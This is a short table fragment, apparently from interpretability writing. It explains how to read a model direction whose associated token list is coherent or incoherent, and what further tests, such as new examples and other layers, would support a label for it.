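| Coherent list | The direction can influence the behaviour, and the list is a reasonable first guess at its label. Natural use still needs swaps or removals within the natural range. | The list may be an accident or reflect groupings in the token table. The direction may also carry information that the model uses elsewhere or not at all, so test new examples and other layers. |
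| Incoherent list | The direction can influence the behaviour, and its effects are a better basis for a label than its tokens. Natural use still needs swaps or removals within the natural range. | There is no evidence yet that the direction represents the concept. The information may still be present, which a test on new examples could show. |
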